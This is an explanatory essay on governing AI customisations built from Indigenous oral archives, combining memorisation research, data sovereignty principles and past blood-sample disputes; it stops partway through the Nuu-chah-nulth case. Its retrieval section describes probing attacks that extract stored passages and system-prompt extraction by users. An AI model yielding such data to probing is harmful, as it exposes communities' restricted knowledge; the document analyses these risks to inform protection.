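# Who governs a model customisation that encodes a community's knowledge

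## What is a model customisation, and where in it does a community's knowledge sit?

A model customisation is anything added to a general-purpose AI model to change what it knows or how it behaves. The general-purpose model is called the base model and usually comes from an outside company. The addition can be a page of written instructions, a searchable collection of documents, or a new set of numbers produced by further training. Universities, archives and Indigenous organisations use such additions to make a writing tool work in a small language, or to let people ask questions about a collection of recorded stories. Each kind of addition stores the community's knowledge in a different form and place, and whoever controls that place has a good deal of control over the knowledge.

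IBM Research and the University of São Paulo worked with Indigenous communities in Brazil on tools for several languages, including Guarani Mbya. Tanner and Kerry (2025) report in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* that one tool, a prototype writing assistant, raised concerns about exposing the community's language and culture online, and that the project leaders decided to pause development until the community reached a consensus. Whether a community could itself stop such an assistant, or take possession of it, depends on what the assistant consists of and where its parts are stored.

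In an invented example, a community's archive holds 500 interviews, 50 from each of ten families. The community's rules restrict 60 of the interviews to certain listeners or seasons, and the speakers in 40 have since died. Each transcript is about 6,000 words long, for a total of about 3 million words. A university hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), and the archive supplies the material for three additions to the model: a glossary in the prompt, a retrieval store and an adapter.

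### The base model and its prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers (the weights), layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights. Software compares the model's predictions with the token that actually followed in some text, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable.

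Few communities can afford to train a model from scratch. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an account of experiments at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens of text, using a cluster of 16,000 processors priced at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The hardware therefore cost at least $400 million. The Waikato researchers instead adapted models that other people had trained, working mostly with consumer graphics cards that they kept on campus beside their data.

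A base model may contain some of a community's knowledge before anyone customises it. Llama 2, released in 2023, could interpret some Māori and answer questions about Māori mythology before the Waikato group had added anything, though its answers were in English. Withdrawing a customisation does not remove this knowledge from the base model.

The simplest customisation is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions stored in a text file on the machine that runs the application. The software places the prompt before the user's question and the model processes the two together, so a glossary entry in the prompt can shape any answer. The Waikato group's prompt instructed the model to use only the passages supplied to it, to state when they did not contain an answer, and to "Only answer in Māori". Anyone who can open the file can copy it, and a user may get the model to repeat parts of it.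 If the model runs on a company's servers, the application sends the prompt there with every question.

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. The Llama 3 models at Waikato accepted 8,000 tokens at a time by default, and the invented archive is about 500 times that size. The prompt in that example therefore holds only a glossary of perhaps 200 words with their meanings, and each entry can name the family that supplied it.

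### The retrieval store

A retrieval store avoids the limit by fetching only the passages needed to answer a question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, divides the process into three stages. During indexing, software cleans the documents, splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During retrieval, the software computes an embedding for the user's question and searches for the passages with the closest embeddings. During generation, it adds those passages to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer.

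Closeness here has an exact definition. For two lists u and v, the usual measure is the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The term u · v means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u as an arrow in space. Suppose each list has only two numbers. A question about eel traps is at (0.6, 0.8), a passage about river weirs at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about a wedding at (0.8, −0.6). All three have length 1. The weir passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the wedding passage 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the weir passage goes to the model. Real lists are much longer. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses a popular embedding model that produces 768 numbers per text.

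At 20 passages per interview, the invented archive becomes 10,000 passages and 7.68 million such numbers. Nobody can read them, but the embedding model computes each list of numbers from the words of one passage, and the list changes when the words change. Someone who has the lists without the texts can still tell which passages concern the same subject and how similar any new sentence is to them. A rule that covers the interviews but not the embeddings could therefore let the university return the transcripts and keep, as a technical index, data derived from every interview.

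Keeping the store on a computer in the community's own office gives only limited protection if the model runs elsewhere. The system sends each question and the matching passages to the machine that runs the model, and whoever runs that machine can log both. Of the five kinds of leakage that Bodea and colleagues identify, four concern data moving through the system and one concerns what users type. For example, an elder's detailed question about a ceremony can itself contain knowledge that ends up in the log.

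The store's main advantage is that its passages can be labelled. If each label gives the passage's interview, family and any restriction, the software can skip the 1,200 passages from restricted interviews unless the person asking has the right to hear them. It can also cite the interviews it used in its answer.

### Full fine-tunes and adapters

A full fine-tune continues the base model's training on chosen texts and can change every weight. It produces a complete new model file as large as the original, which is 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Whoever holds the file can run or copy it without the interviews.

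An adapter needs far fewer numbers. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights alone and trains two thin tables beside each large one that it adapts. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is the adapter's rank. Take a W of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, or 0.78% as many. At about that ratio, an adapter for the whole 16-gigabyte model comes to roughly 100 megabytes and fits on any memory stick.

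The adapter is a separate file that is useless without its base model, but if the base model is open-weight, anyone with a copy of the adapter can obtain both. An operator can also permanently add the adapter's update, BA, to the base model's weights, W. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then behaves just as it did with the adapter kept separate. The operator's working copy becomes an ordinary full set of weights with no visible sign of the adapter.

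A model needs no search to use the knowledge in a fine-tune. It computes every token of every answer with the altered matrices, and all the interviews in the training data adjusted the same numbers. No entry in B or A comes from one family alone, so removing a family's influence is far harder than deleting its passages from a store.

Fine-tuning can also fail outright. The Waikato researchers trained Llama 2 on a mixture that included machine-translated instructions and sentences from theses in Māori. The resulting model sometimes repeated one word endlessly. One answer listed the governments of India and Asia as the parties to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The researchers attributed the problems to poor or scarce data and turned to retrieval, which also gave mixed results. The models they used dated from 2022 to 2024. Current models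 are far stronger, but a better base model does not by itself supply good text in a small language.

### How much training text comes back out

Researchers say a model has memorised a text when it can reproduce the text. Whether an adapter can reproduce the interviews depends on how its makers trained it and what the user types.

Software that always picks the most probable next token will reproduce a passage exactly if every token in it has a probability above one half, because no other token can then be more probable. To see how much exact text an adapter can hold, Xu and colleagues trained adapters to store a phone book. At rank 16, the adapted Qwen3-8B returned 84.8% of the entries exactly and Llama 3.1 8B returned 37.8%. At rank 64, the figures were 100% and 59.3%. An adapter of ordinary size can therefore hold verbatim text, though how much depends on the base model.

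Training without that aim can also make a model memorise its documents. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B to 150 documents from each of three fields, using eight copies of each document and six passes over the data. Given 50 tokens from a training document, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 91% to 93% of the documents, depending on the field. They also mixed 100 fictional account records into other training data. With three copies of each record, the model reproduced 77% of the records in full, and with eight copies it reproduced all of them.

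Eight copies of each document over six passes make 48 exposures, which is heavy training. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often an item must appear before a model recalls it. They trained rank-16 adapters in three passes on data containing between 1 and 50 copies of planted email addresses and phone numbers, then prompted the model with the words that preceded each one. Llama-3.2-1B returned 16.4% of the items with 5 copies, 64.4% with 10 and 94.7% with 20. Gemma-2-2B returned 46.9% with 5 copies. Gemma-3-1B stayed near zero up to 10 copies and reached 61.7% only at 50.

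The finding on repetition matters most for an oral archive, because families tell the same things. If ten relatives each describe where a certain grave lies, the training data contain that fact ten times, and restricting one of the ten interviews does little to hide it. The rates above do not apply directly, because they come from short fixed strings and models of 1 to 2 billion weights, and relatives seldom use identical words.

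Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. The models then returned none of the planted items in 9,600 attempts, but their accuracy on a test of inference between sentences fell from 79% to 47% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B. This tradeoff is awkward for a community that wants a model to pick up the speech of a few hundred people, because the method limits what the model takes from each example.

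Other measurements are more reassuring. Wang and Li found almost no copying from rank-16 adapters on the older GPT-2 models, even when the training data contained 20 copies of each text. A full fine-tune of the smallest GPT-2, by contrast, paraphrased its training data in more than half of its samples. Much of the disagreement between studies probably arises because Wang and Li started each sample from a blank prompt, while the studies that found high rates of copying supplied words from the training texts.

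*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how the prompt affects recall in two base models and a version of one given further training, mostly on Danish. Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher when the prompt was the opening of a training document than when it was an ordinary sentence. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much as they did from the openings, but most of that text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. An ordinary user of the invented archive's chatbot would therefore seldom see it recite an interview. Someone who already has the opening lines, such as a former researcher or a reader of a published excerpt, would be more likely to.

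The size of the training collection probably also affects how much a model memorises. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a model further trained on a Portuguese web collection of 41 billion tokens. When prompted with the first half of a document, the model matched at most six consecutive words of the real continuation in over 99% of tests. The invented archive is about ten thousand times smaller, and a trainer would probably go through it several times so that it had enough effect on the model. A small language may add to the risk of memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which, among similar languages, those with fewer resources tended to show more memorisation.

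### How much a retrieval store gives away

A retrieval store exists to show its text, so the worry is how much of it a determined outsider can collect. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put 200 probing questions to systems that ran on different models and had no filter against probing. They scored each attempt against the largest number of distinct passages that 200 questions could have fetched. On a store of company emails, the best attempt collected 88.3% of that maximum from a system running Gemini 3 Flash. The same probing collected only 6.8% when the system ran DeepSeek-V3, but another style of probing collected 64.4%, so changing the model is weak protection. Models that follow instructions better also tended to leak more.

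If each question fetched five passages from the invented archive, 200 questions would make 1,000 fetches, and a result of 88.3% would mean obtaining 883 of the archive's 10,000 passages. The model can repeat only what the search retrieves. If the store checks permissions before the search, this kind of probing cannot reach restricted passages, provided that the labels are right and the operator leaves the check on. An adapter has no comparable step, so if it was trained on restricted interviews, every user's question runs through weights that those interviews helped to shape.

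When a store and an adapter run together, a sentence from an interview can reach an answer by either route. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) distinguish between text that a model recalls from its weights and text in its input, which may come from retrieved passages, the earlier conversation or the current question. They count an item as recalled only if it is missing from the input. In their main experiment, this rule excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks. A family that wants to know how its words got into an answer therefore needs both the answer and the operator's record of what the model received.

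For the invented archive, the three additions compare as follows.

| Artefact | Form | Holder | Ease of copying | Traceability to a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary prompt | Plain text, about 200 entries | The university, on the machine that runs the application | Trivial for anyone who can open the file; users may draw parts of it out | High, if each entry names the family that supplied it |
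| Retrieval store | 10,000 passages with their embeddings, in a database | The university, or the community on its own server; the model's host receives whatever passages the search fetches | Easy for anyone with access to the database; other users can collect passages by repeated questioning | High: each passage and its embedding can carry the interview, the family and any restriction |
| Adapter | Roughly 100 megabytes of weights | The university, and anyone to whom it has given a copy | Easy for anyone with access to the file, and usable anywhere because the base model is open-weight; chat users cannot download it | Low: a list of the training data shows who contributed, but not whose words shaped a given answer |

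## Do the principles of Indigenous data sovereignty reach a trained model?

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that data about Indigenous peoples, lands and cultures should be subject to those peoples' own laws and governance. Its supporters wrote the main sets of principles between 1998 and 2019, largely with surveys, health records and research collections in mind. It is harder to say whether the principles cover a trained model such as the adapter in the invented archive, which contains no transcript that anyone could read or hand back but would not exist without the interviews. If they cover the adapter as well as the transcripts, the community has a claim to govern it whatever the university's contract says; otherwise, the university could keep it.

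### Where the principles came from

OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) came out of a dispute about surveys. In 1994 the Canadian government decided to exclude First Nations people living on reserves from three major population surveys, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*. Two years later the Assembly of First Nations, a national advocacy organisation that takes its mandates from First Nations chiefs, formed a committee to design its own health survey. In 1998 the committee agreed on ownership, control and access, and it added possession soon afterwards.

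In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre defines the four terms. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves wherever it is and decide who else may see it. Possession is physical control of the data, which the centre regards as the way to assert and protect ownership.

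The Māori principles have a different starting point, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, grew out of a July 2015 workshop on what the declaration implied for data. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) has six headings: authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. It defines Māori data as any digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. Māori have a right to control the use and reuse of this data as well as its collection. The network also wants a record of where each dataset came from and why it was collected, which OCAP's four definitions do not mention.

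Maiam nayri Wingara, an Indigenous data sovereignty collective, and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute issued the *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018) from a summit in Canberra. They addressed it to everyone in Australia who creates, analyses or reuses data or is involved in data infrastructure. Reconciliation Australia's *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty Conference 2025* reproduces the collective's definitions. Indigenous data is information or knowledge "in any format or medium" that is about Indigenous peoples and may affect them. Sovereignty is the right to exercise ownership over that data, and governance is the right to decide what data people collect, access and use, and how and why they do so.

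CARE is the international set of principles, and stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, trace it to a 2019 meeting in Basque territory where participants formed the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. Members of the alliance study how CARE fits with the FAIR principles, which scientists use to try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four FAIR criteria without benefiting the people it describes.

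Te Mana Raraunga and many other groups also rely on the UN Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, along with their intellectual property over both. The article includes oral traditions and literatures among its examples, but it does not mention data. The Declaration is also not a treaty.

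### Possession, control and location

These texts overlap a good deal, but they differ on who must physically hold the data. The table applies each text to the invented adapter, assuming that the text covers the adapter and that the archive belongs to a people within the text's scope.

| Text | Peoples covered | Rule on where data sits | If only the university holds the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
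| OCAP | First Nations in Canada | In the First Nation's physical control | Falls short on possession, however good the contract |
| Te Mana Raraunga's principles | Māori | In New Zealand whenever possible, on terms that strengthen Māori control | Acceptable if Māori control the arrangement |
| Maiam nayri Wingara's definitions | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples | None | Acceptable if the community decides on access and reuse |
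| CARE | Indigenous peoples worldwide | None | Acceptable if the community has real authority and benefits |
| Article 31 | Indigenous peoples worldwide | None | Depends on whether the adapter counts as heritage or knowledge |

The case for possession is that a university may change its policy, lose its funding or suffer a data breach despite its promises, and a community without a copy can then only complain. But possession is expensive, because somebody has to run the servers and keep them secure. Maiam nayri Wingara (2023) likewise tied data governance to equipping Indigenous leaders and practitioners with skills and infrastructure. A community that holds an adapter can use it, but the file is so easy to copy that the community controls it only while nobody else has it.

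No local set of principles transfers automatically to another people. The First Nations Information Governance Centre describes OCAP as specifically First Nations, not Indigenous, and it registered the name as a trademark after researchers misrepresented the principles. Carroll and colleagues warn against importing principles from one place to another. CARE has not replaced the local sets either. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls local principles and protocols vital for governing emerging technologies.

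### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

The fullest attempt to extend data principles to models comes from New Zealand. *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) treats an algorithm as a particular use of data and concludes that the rules for Māori data apply to it. The paper defines an algorithm as a whole "algorithmic system", an iterative decision-making process driven by people, data and code. The system includes the funders, the motives, the design, the outputs and the decisions people base on those outputs. Under that definition, the adapter, its system prompt and the committee that decides who may log in are all part of one system.

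Any of three conditions brings a system under Māori authority:

- It uses Māori data.
- Someone applies it to Māori individuals or groups. A hospital's risk score for Māori patients would qualify even if its makers had trained it entirely on overseas records.
- It concerns environments in which Māori have rights and interests, as a model that set catch limits on a Māori fishing ground would.

Brown and colleagues keep Te Mana Raraunga's six headings and put three sub-principles under each. Five of the 18 bear most directly on who governs a customisation:

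- **Control.** Māori have the right to control an algorithm's development and use, from its motives and design to its maintenance and deployment.
- **Storage.** Decisions about where inputs, code and outputs sit must strengthen Māori control. Inputs and outputs should stay in New Zealand whenever possible.
- **Consent.** Any Māori community to which someone applies an algorithm must give free, prior and informed consent to its development and its use.
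- **Redress.** Māori may challenge an output or outcome when someone has applied the algorithm to them, and developers must provide a way to do so.
- **Restriction.** Māori decide which inputs and outputs are tapu (restricted) and which are noa (accessible).

These rules fit a government agency's scoring system better than a language model, because Brown and colleagues wrote them mainly to find and correct bias against Māori in automated decisions. The consent rule protects the communities an algorithm is used on. If the university trained an adapter on Māori interviews and offered it only to students overseas, that rule alone would not require anyone's consent. But another sub-principle requires any use of Māori data inside an algorithm to uphold the original data principles too, and Te Mana Raraunga requires free, prior and informed consent for the collection and use of all data from or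 about Māori.

Redress has a gap that is harder to close, because it covers people to whom an algorithm is applied. If a storyteller's words appear in an answer to a stranger, the university has not applied the algorithm to the storyteller. The storyteller would have to rely on a more general rule that makes developers accountable to the communities an algorithm affects.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot that retells stories makes decisions at all. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), a two-page summary of the same ideas, defines an algorithmic system by outputs that people use "for decision-making or support". However, Brown and colleagues list "AI systems" and "models" as ordinary synonyms for what they mean, so they probably did not intend a narrow reading.

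A later paper, *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* by O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues, suggests that a community that has contributed data or design to an algorithm may appropriately keep "a degree of" guardianship and sovereignty over the system. The community could restrict access to the system or decide who may use it and for what, for example through a licence. This claim is weaker than the one in Brown and colleagues' paper, that Māori have a right to control the system outright, but it is easier to defend when a model has many contributors.

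O'Neale and colleagues recommend open-source methods for transparency, because a public code repository shows who changed what and when. Their only objection to openness is to the expectation that Indigenous developers should donate their work, since free reuse by outside institutions can take away the benefit meant for the community.

### The chiefs' resolution in Canada

On 3 December 2025, chiefs meeting in Ottawa adopted by consensus the Assembly of First Nations resolution *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It records their complaint that outside researchers had appropriated First Nations knowledge and data for profit, and that some people had used data without authorisation to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages and culture. The chiefs directed the Assembly's languages committee to work with other committees on a national strategy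 for AI and First Nations data by December 2026.

The chiefs also called on the AFN to send the federal government a policy with strict regulations in line with OCAP. The regulations should make clear how any AI is created and operated, guarantee that First Nations are compensated for the use of their data and knowledge, promote responsible sharing, and secure digital sovereignty. They wanted the government to obtain free, prior and informed consent from any First Nation that its own use of AI might affect. They affirmed that First Nations will control which of their data is shared and "who may access data products". They did not define a data product, but an adapter trained on First Nations interviews is a natural example.

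As of 5 December 2026, the AFN does not appear to have published the strategy. The chiefs may still receive it on time, because their next assembly runs from 8 to 10 December, according to the Assembly of First Nations' *Special Chiefs Assembly 2026* (2026). Another draft resolution, on AI, knowledge systems and data, was number 51 in the Assembly of First Nations' *On Time Draft Resolutions Package AGA 2026* (2026) for the July meeting. The chiefs passed 38 of 58 resolutions at that meeting. The Assembly of First Nations' bulletin *AFN Annual General Assembly* (2026) describes several of them but none on AI, so it is unclear whether number 51 passed.

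The federal government meanwhile released its own plan on 4 June 2026, according to the Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mentions hearing from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders and receiving advice from a 28-member task force. The chiefs had complained in their resolution that the AFN had no representative on that task force. Any First Nations strategy will therefore have to change a national plan that already exists.

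### The argument from data to model

Brown and colleagues move from data to algorithms in one step, by definition. Spelled out for a trained model, the argument needs four premises:

1. A people has authority over data that comes from it or describes it.
2. This authority covers the use and reuse of the data as well as its collection and storage.
3. Training a model on data is a use of the data.
4. Authority over a use extends to what the use produces.

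It follows that a people has authority over a model trained on its data.

Data sovereignty rests on the claim that a people has authority over its data, and anyone who rejects that claim will reject the rest of the argument. The Māori and Australian texts explicitly extend this authority to use and reuse, and OCAP covers how people may store, interpret, use or share information. It is hard to deny that training is a use, since the software has to read every interview. First Nations created OCAP for survey data, which is collected to produce statistics, so the principles can apply even if training extracts only statistical patterns, as a developer might argue.

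Together these premises give the community authority over training, so it may refuse or set conditions. They do not yet give it authority over the finished adapter, because the adapter runs without the interviews. Similarly, a historian may use an archive with permission to write a book, but few people would conclude that the archive governs the book. Most of the disagreement will therefore be about the last premise, that authority over a use extends to what that use produces.

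One argument that the principles reach an adapter is that it still contains the data. If it can reproduce an interview, it is an unusual kind of copy, and the phrase "any format or medium" would cover it. This argument works well for heavily trained adapters, such as those in which Xu and colleagues stored a phone book. But a claim based only on memorisation would weaken whenever engineers found a way to reduce memorisation.

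A stronger defence starts from the right to refuse. A community that may refuse training may also allow it on conditions, including conditions on the resulting model. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar practice in genetics, where Indigenous researchers treat DNA as on loan, so that the group keeps control after the sample leaves the body. If permission would have come with conditions on the model, a developer who trained without permission should not end up with more freedom than one who asked.

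The adapter also continues to affect the community after training ends. Unlike a book, whose contents are fixed, a model produces new statements about a people every day, in something like that people's own voice, and users may take them as authoritative. This gives the community a reason to want continuing authority over the model, though the reason is weaker the less an output concerns the community.

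### Three models

In the first case, the fine-tune is trained only on the archive, so everything that distinguishes the adapted model from its base comes from the interviews and the trainer's choices. Merging the adapter into the base model changes little. The base model is public, so anyone with the merged weights can subtract the original ones and recover the adapter's update, apart from rounding errors. All the defences of the last premise apply here. The university's engineers also have a claim, since they chose the settings and paid for the computing. Their work is a reason to share decisions with them, but it does not cancel the community's authority. That authority covers the adapter, not what other people do with the base model.

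Brown and colleagues' argument cannot extend to an entire base model in which the community's texts are only a trace. At two tokens per word, the invented archive would come to 6 million tokens, or one in every 2.5 million of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Brown and colleagues set no minimum amount of Māori data, so a literal reading would put the entire model under Māori authority because of a few web pages. Every other people with a few pages in the training data could make the same claim, and each could veto what another had allowed.

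A community's texts can still support a claim when they are a small share of a model's training data. A few million tokens may be most of the text the model was trained on in a small language, so their influence there can be greater than their volume suggests. The community's claim over how the model behaves in that language is therefore much stronger than its claim over the model as a whole. The AFN resolution's demands for transparency and compensation can also reasonably be applied in a more limited form. A developer can disclose that it used a people's texts, pay for them and leave them out of the next training run, without handing over the model.

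For the last case, suppose the university's chatbot generates 100,000 questions and answers about the community's stories, and a company trains its own model on them without holding any interviews. Te Mana Raraunga's definition covers information *about* Māori as well as information from them, so for a Māori archive the generated answers would themselves be Māori data. Brown and colleagues also give Māori the decision on whether to restrict outputs. It is a short inference from these definitions that the company has used governed data, so the same argument applies to its model. This includes answers the chatbot made up, because a false story about a people is still information about them, and they have good reason to object to it.

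If the company uses the same chatbot to generate arithmetic exercises in English, the claim lapses because nothing in the exercises is about the community or recognisably from it. Between these extremes, authority depends on records. A company that buys a mixed collection of generated text may not know that some of it began in an oral archive. Brown and colleagues ask developers to make the use of Māori data clear throughout the process, but if one seller carelessly omits this information, later buyers lose the record.

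### Objections

Some people will argue that a language belongs to nobody, because its speakers share it with neighbours, learners and relatives who moved away, and a council with authority over the language could forbid its own critics to write in it. This seems right about a language as a system of sounds, words and grammar. But the archive consists of recordings that particular people made, and a council can govern those without governing anyone's speech. The Māori definition is harder to defend against this objection, because it includes information about the language and so would cover a word list that one speaker compiled alone at home. Te Mana Raraunga wants individual and group rights balanced and holds that the group's rights prevail "in some contexts", but it does not specify which.

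Authority over data need not mean ownership of facts. A diagnosis is a fact, and patients do not need to own it to have a say over who reads their medical records. OCAP's definition of ownership makes the same comparison with personal information, and Brown and colleagues prefer stewardship to ownership. A people that owned facts about itself could suppress research that embarrassed its leaders. Carroll and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that data sovereignty depends on Indigenous governments taking a broadly democratic approach to research, or at least not using regulation to censor their own people. The comparison with medical records also implies a limit to a community's authority. Anyone can observe when a plant flowers, so someone who learns this independently owes the archive nothing, but someone who took it from a restricted interview has an obligation to the archive.

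One objection is that the data may have so many sources that nobody can identify the right authority. This already happens in health research without AI. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers who pool records from many people often cannot find one governing council to supervise them, and a Canadian study of end-of-life care among urban Indigenous patients had to develop an alternative to OCAP. The objection largely succeeds for a base model, but it is usually weaker for a customisation, because somebody assembled the texts and knows where they came from. If two nations share a language and both contributed recordings, that is a reason for them to decide jointly, not for authority to pass to the university by default. Which people within a nation may decide is a separate question about consent.

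Some Indigenous scholars make the opposite objection, that the argument concedes too much by calling knowledge data. Carroll and colleagues argue that Indigenous knowledge cannot be separated from the people who hold it, the land and the obligations that come with it, and that treating it as data reduces it to fragments that are easily exploited. On this view, authority over an adapter is worth having, but the adapter still does not hold the community's knowledge. A community could accept that data sovereignty extends to trained models and still decide that some stories should never be used to train a model.

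The most practical objection is that principles without legal force bind only those who agree to follow them. The First Nations Information Governance Centre maintains that no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its information, and gives this as a large part of the reason for creating OCAP. New Zealand has gone somewhat further. Brown and colleagues point out that the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, has recognised that data can be taonga, or treasured possessions. They also note that a 2022 statute requires the government's chief statistician to engage with Māori communities when collecting data. Those duties fall on the Crown, however, and a foreign AI company is not a party to the Treaty of Waitangi.

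The principles can still have force where a community holds something a developer needs. First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up research review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. A university that wants the invented archive's interviews has to accept the archive's terms, but a company that collects text from the web or trains on another model's output needs nothing from the archive and can ignore those terms. Peoples whose states offer no path to recognition are in the worst position, and Carroll and colleagues expect them to have to rely on human rights cases and international pressure.

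## What did earlier disputes over research samples and records settle?

Indigenous peoples disputed universities' use of their blood and DNA long before anyone trained a language model on their stories. In four of those disputes, in the United States, Canada and southern Africa, communities without a clear legal right to their data recovered samples and received apologies and a little money. Some also set up bodies to vet later research. No court in these cases decided whether a people has authority over material taken from its members.

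Disputes usually arose from secondary use, in which researchers reuse material collected for one study in another. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US federal protections for human subjects do not cover research on samples that nobody can link to a named person. But the samples often remain labelled with the group's name, so a finding about mental illness or ancestry can still harm all its members.

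### The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona State University

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 registered members in 2010, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU), to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. The Arizona Court of Appeals described what happened next in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), relying mostly on a later investigator's report. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. She almost immediately prepared a grant application to study schizophrenia, which was successful.

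According to the court, researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* gives similar numbers, about 100 people in June 1990 and about 130 between 1991 and 1994, but *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the total at about 400. It also says that all 400 signed a consent form, while *Health Law* (2011) says that about 100 people did. The form allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the donors understood that the study was about diabetes.

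In November 1991 Markow reported that tribe members were too genetically similar for her to conclude that the disease had a genetic cause. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the blood. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations, along with papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

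Martin learned of the other studies in 2002. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked what permission the donors had given, but got no clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation. The university offered an outside investigation, and the lawyer who conducted it wrote a 152-page report with 319 exhibits.

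In February 2004, 52 members of the tribe sued, and a week later they offered to settle for $10 million. The tribe offered to settle for $50 million a week before it filed its own lawsuit in March. Lawyers for the members wrote that many of their clients were now afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for a diagnosis. A trial judge dismissed the tribe's case because its settlement letters had not explained how it arrived at $50 million, and the members' case failed on similar grounds. The appeals court reversed both rulings in November 2008, but it decided only what such letters must contain and left open whether the research was lawful.

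The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents settled in April 2010. Their joint statement (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood and payments to 41 plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) puts the payments at $700,000 in total, or about $17,000 each. ASU also agreed to help seek outside funding for a clinic and a high school, and tribe members became eligible for scholarships at three state universities.

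Markow denied any wrongdoing. She replied publicly in May 2010 that the university's ethics committee had approved genetic studies of diabetes and other medical disorders, that the participants had signed consent forms, and that the investigation had found no misconduct. She thought the university had settled to avoid costly litigation. The plaintiffs' lawyers had read the same investigation as clear proof of numerous violations. The science writer Ricki Lewis later argued that the wrongs the tribe described "never happened". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* objected that Lewis did not appear to have spoken to a single Havasupai. The consent form's wording supports Markow on schizophrenia, which is plainly a behavioural or medical disorder, but it is much harder to read as covering research on the peopling of the Americas.

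### The Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples

The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island, where arthritis and related diseases are unusually common. Ryk Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), received $330,000 from Health Canada to study whether the cause was hereditary. His team collected blood from 883 people between April 1982 and September 1985. In September 2000, the Nuu-chah-nulth newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa revealed how the blood had been used, in an article titled *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology*.

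The consent form covered rheumatic disease and a search for genetic markers. Ward found no markers that explained the arthritis, and he told his funder but not the donors. He took the blood with him when he moved to the University of Utah in 1986 and then to Oxford. A US grant of $172,000 paid for further genetic research. In a 1991 paper, Ward concluded that the Nuu-chah-nulth had been a distinct genetic group for 41,000 to 78,000 years.

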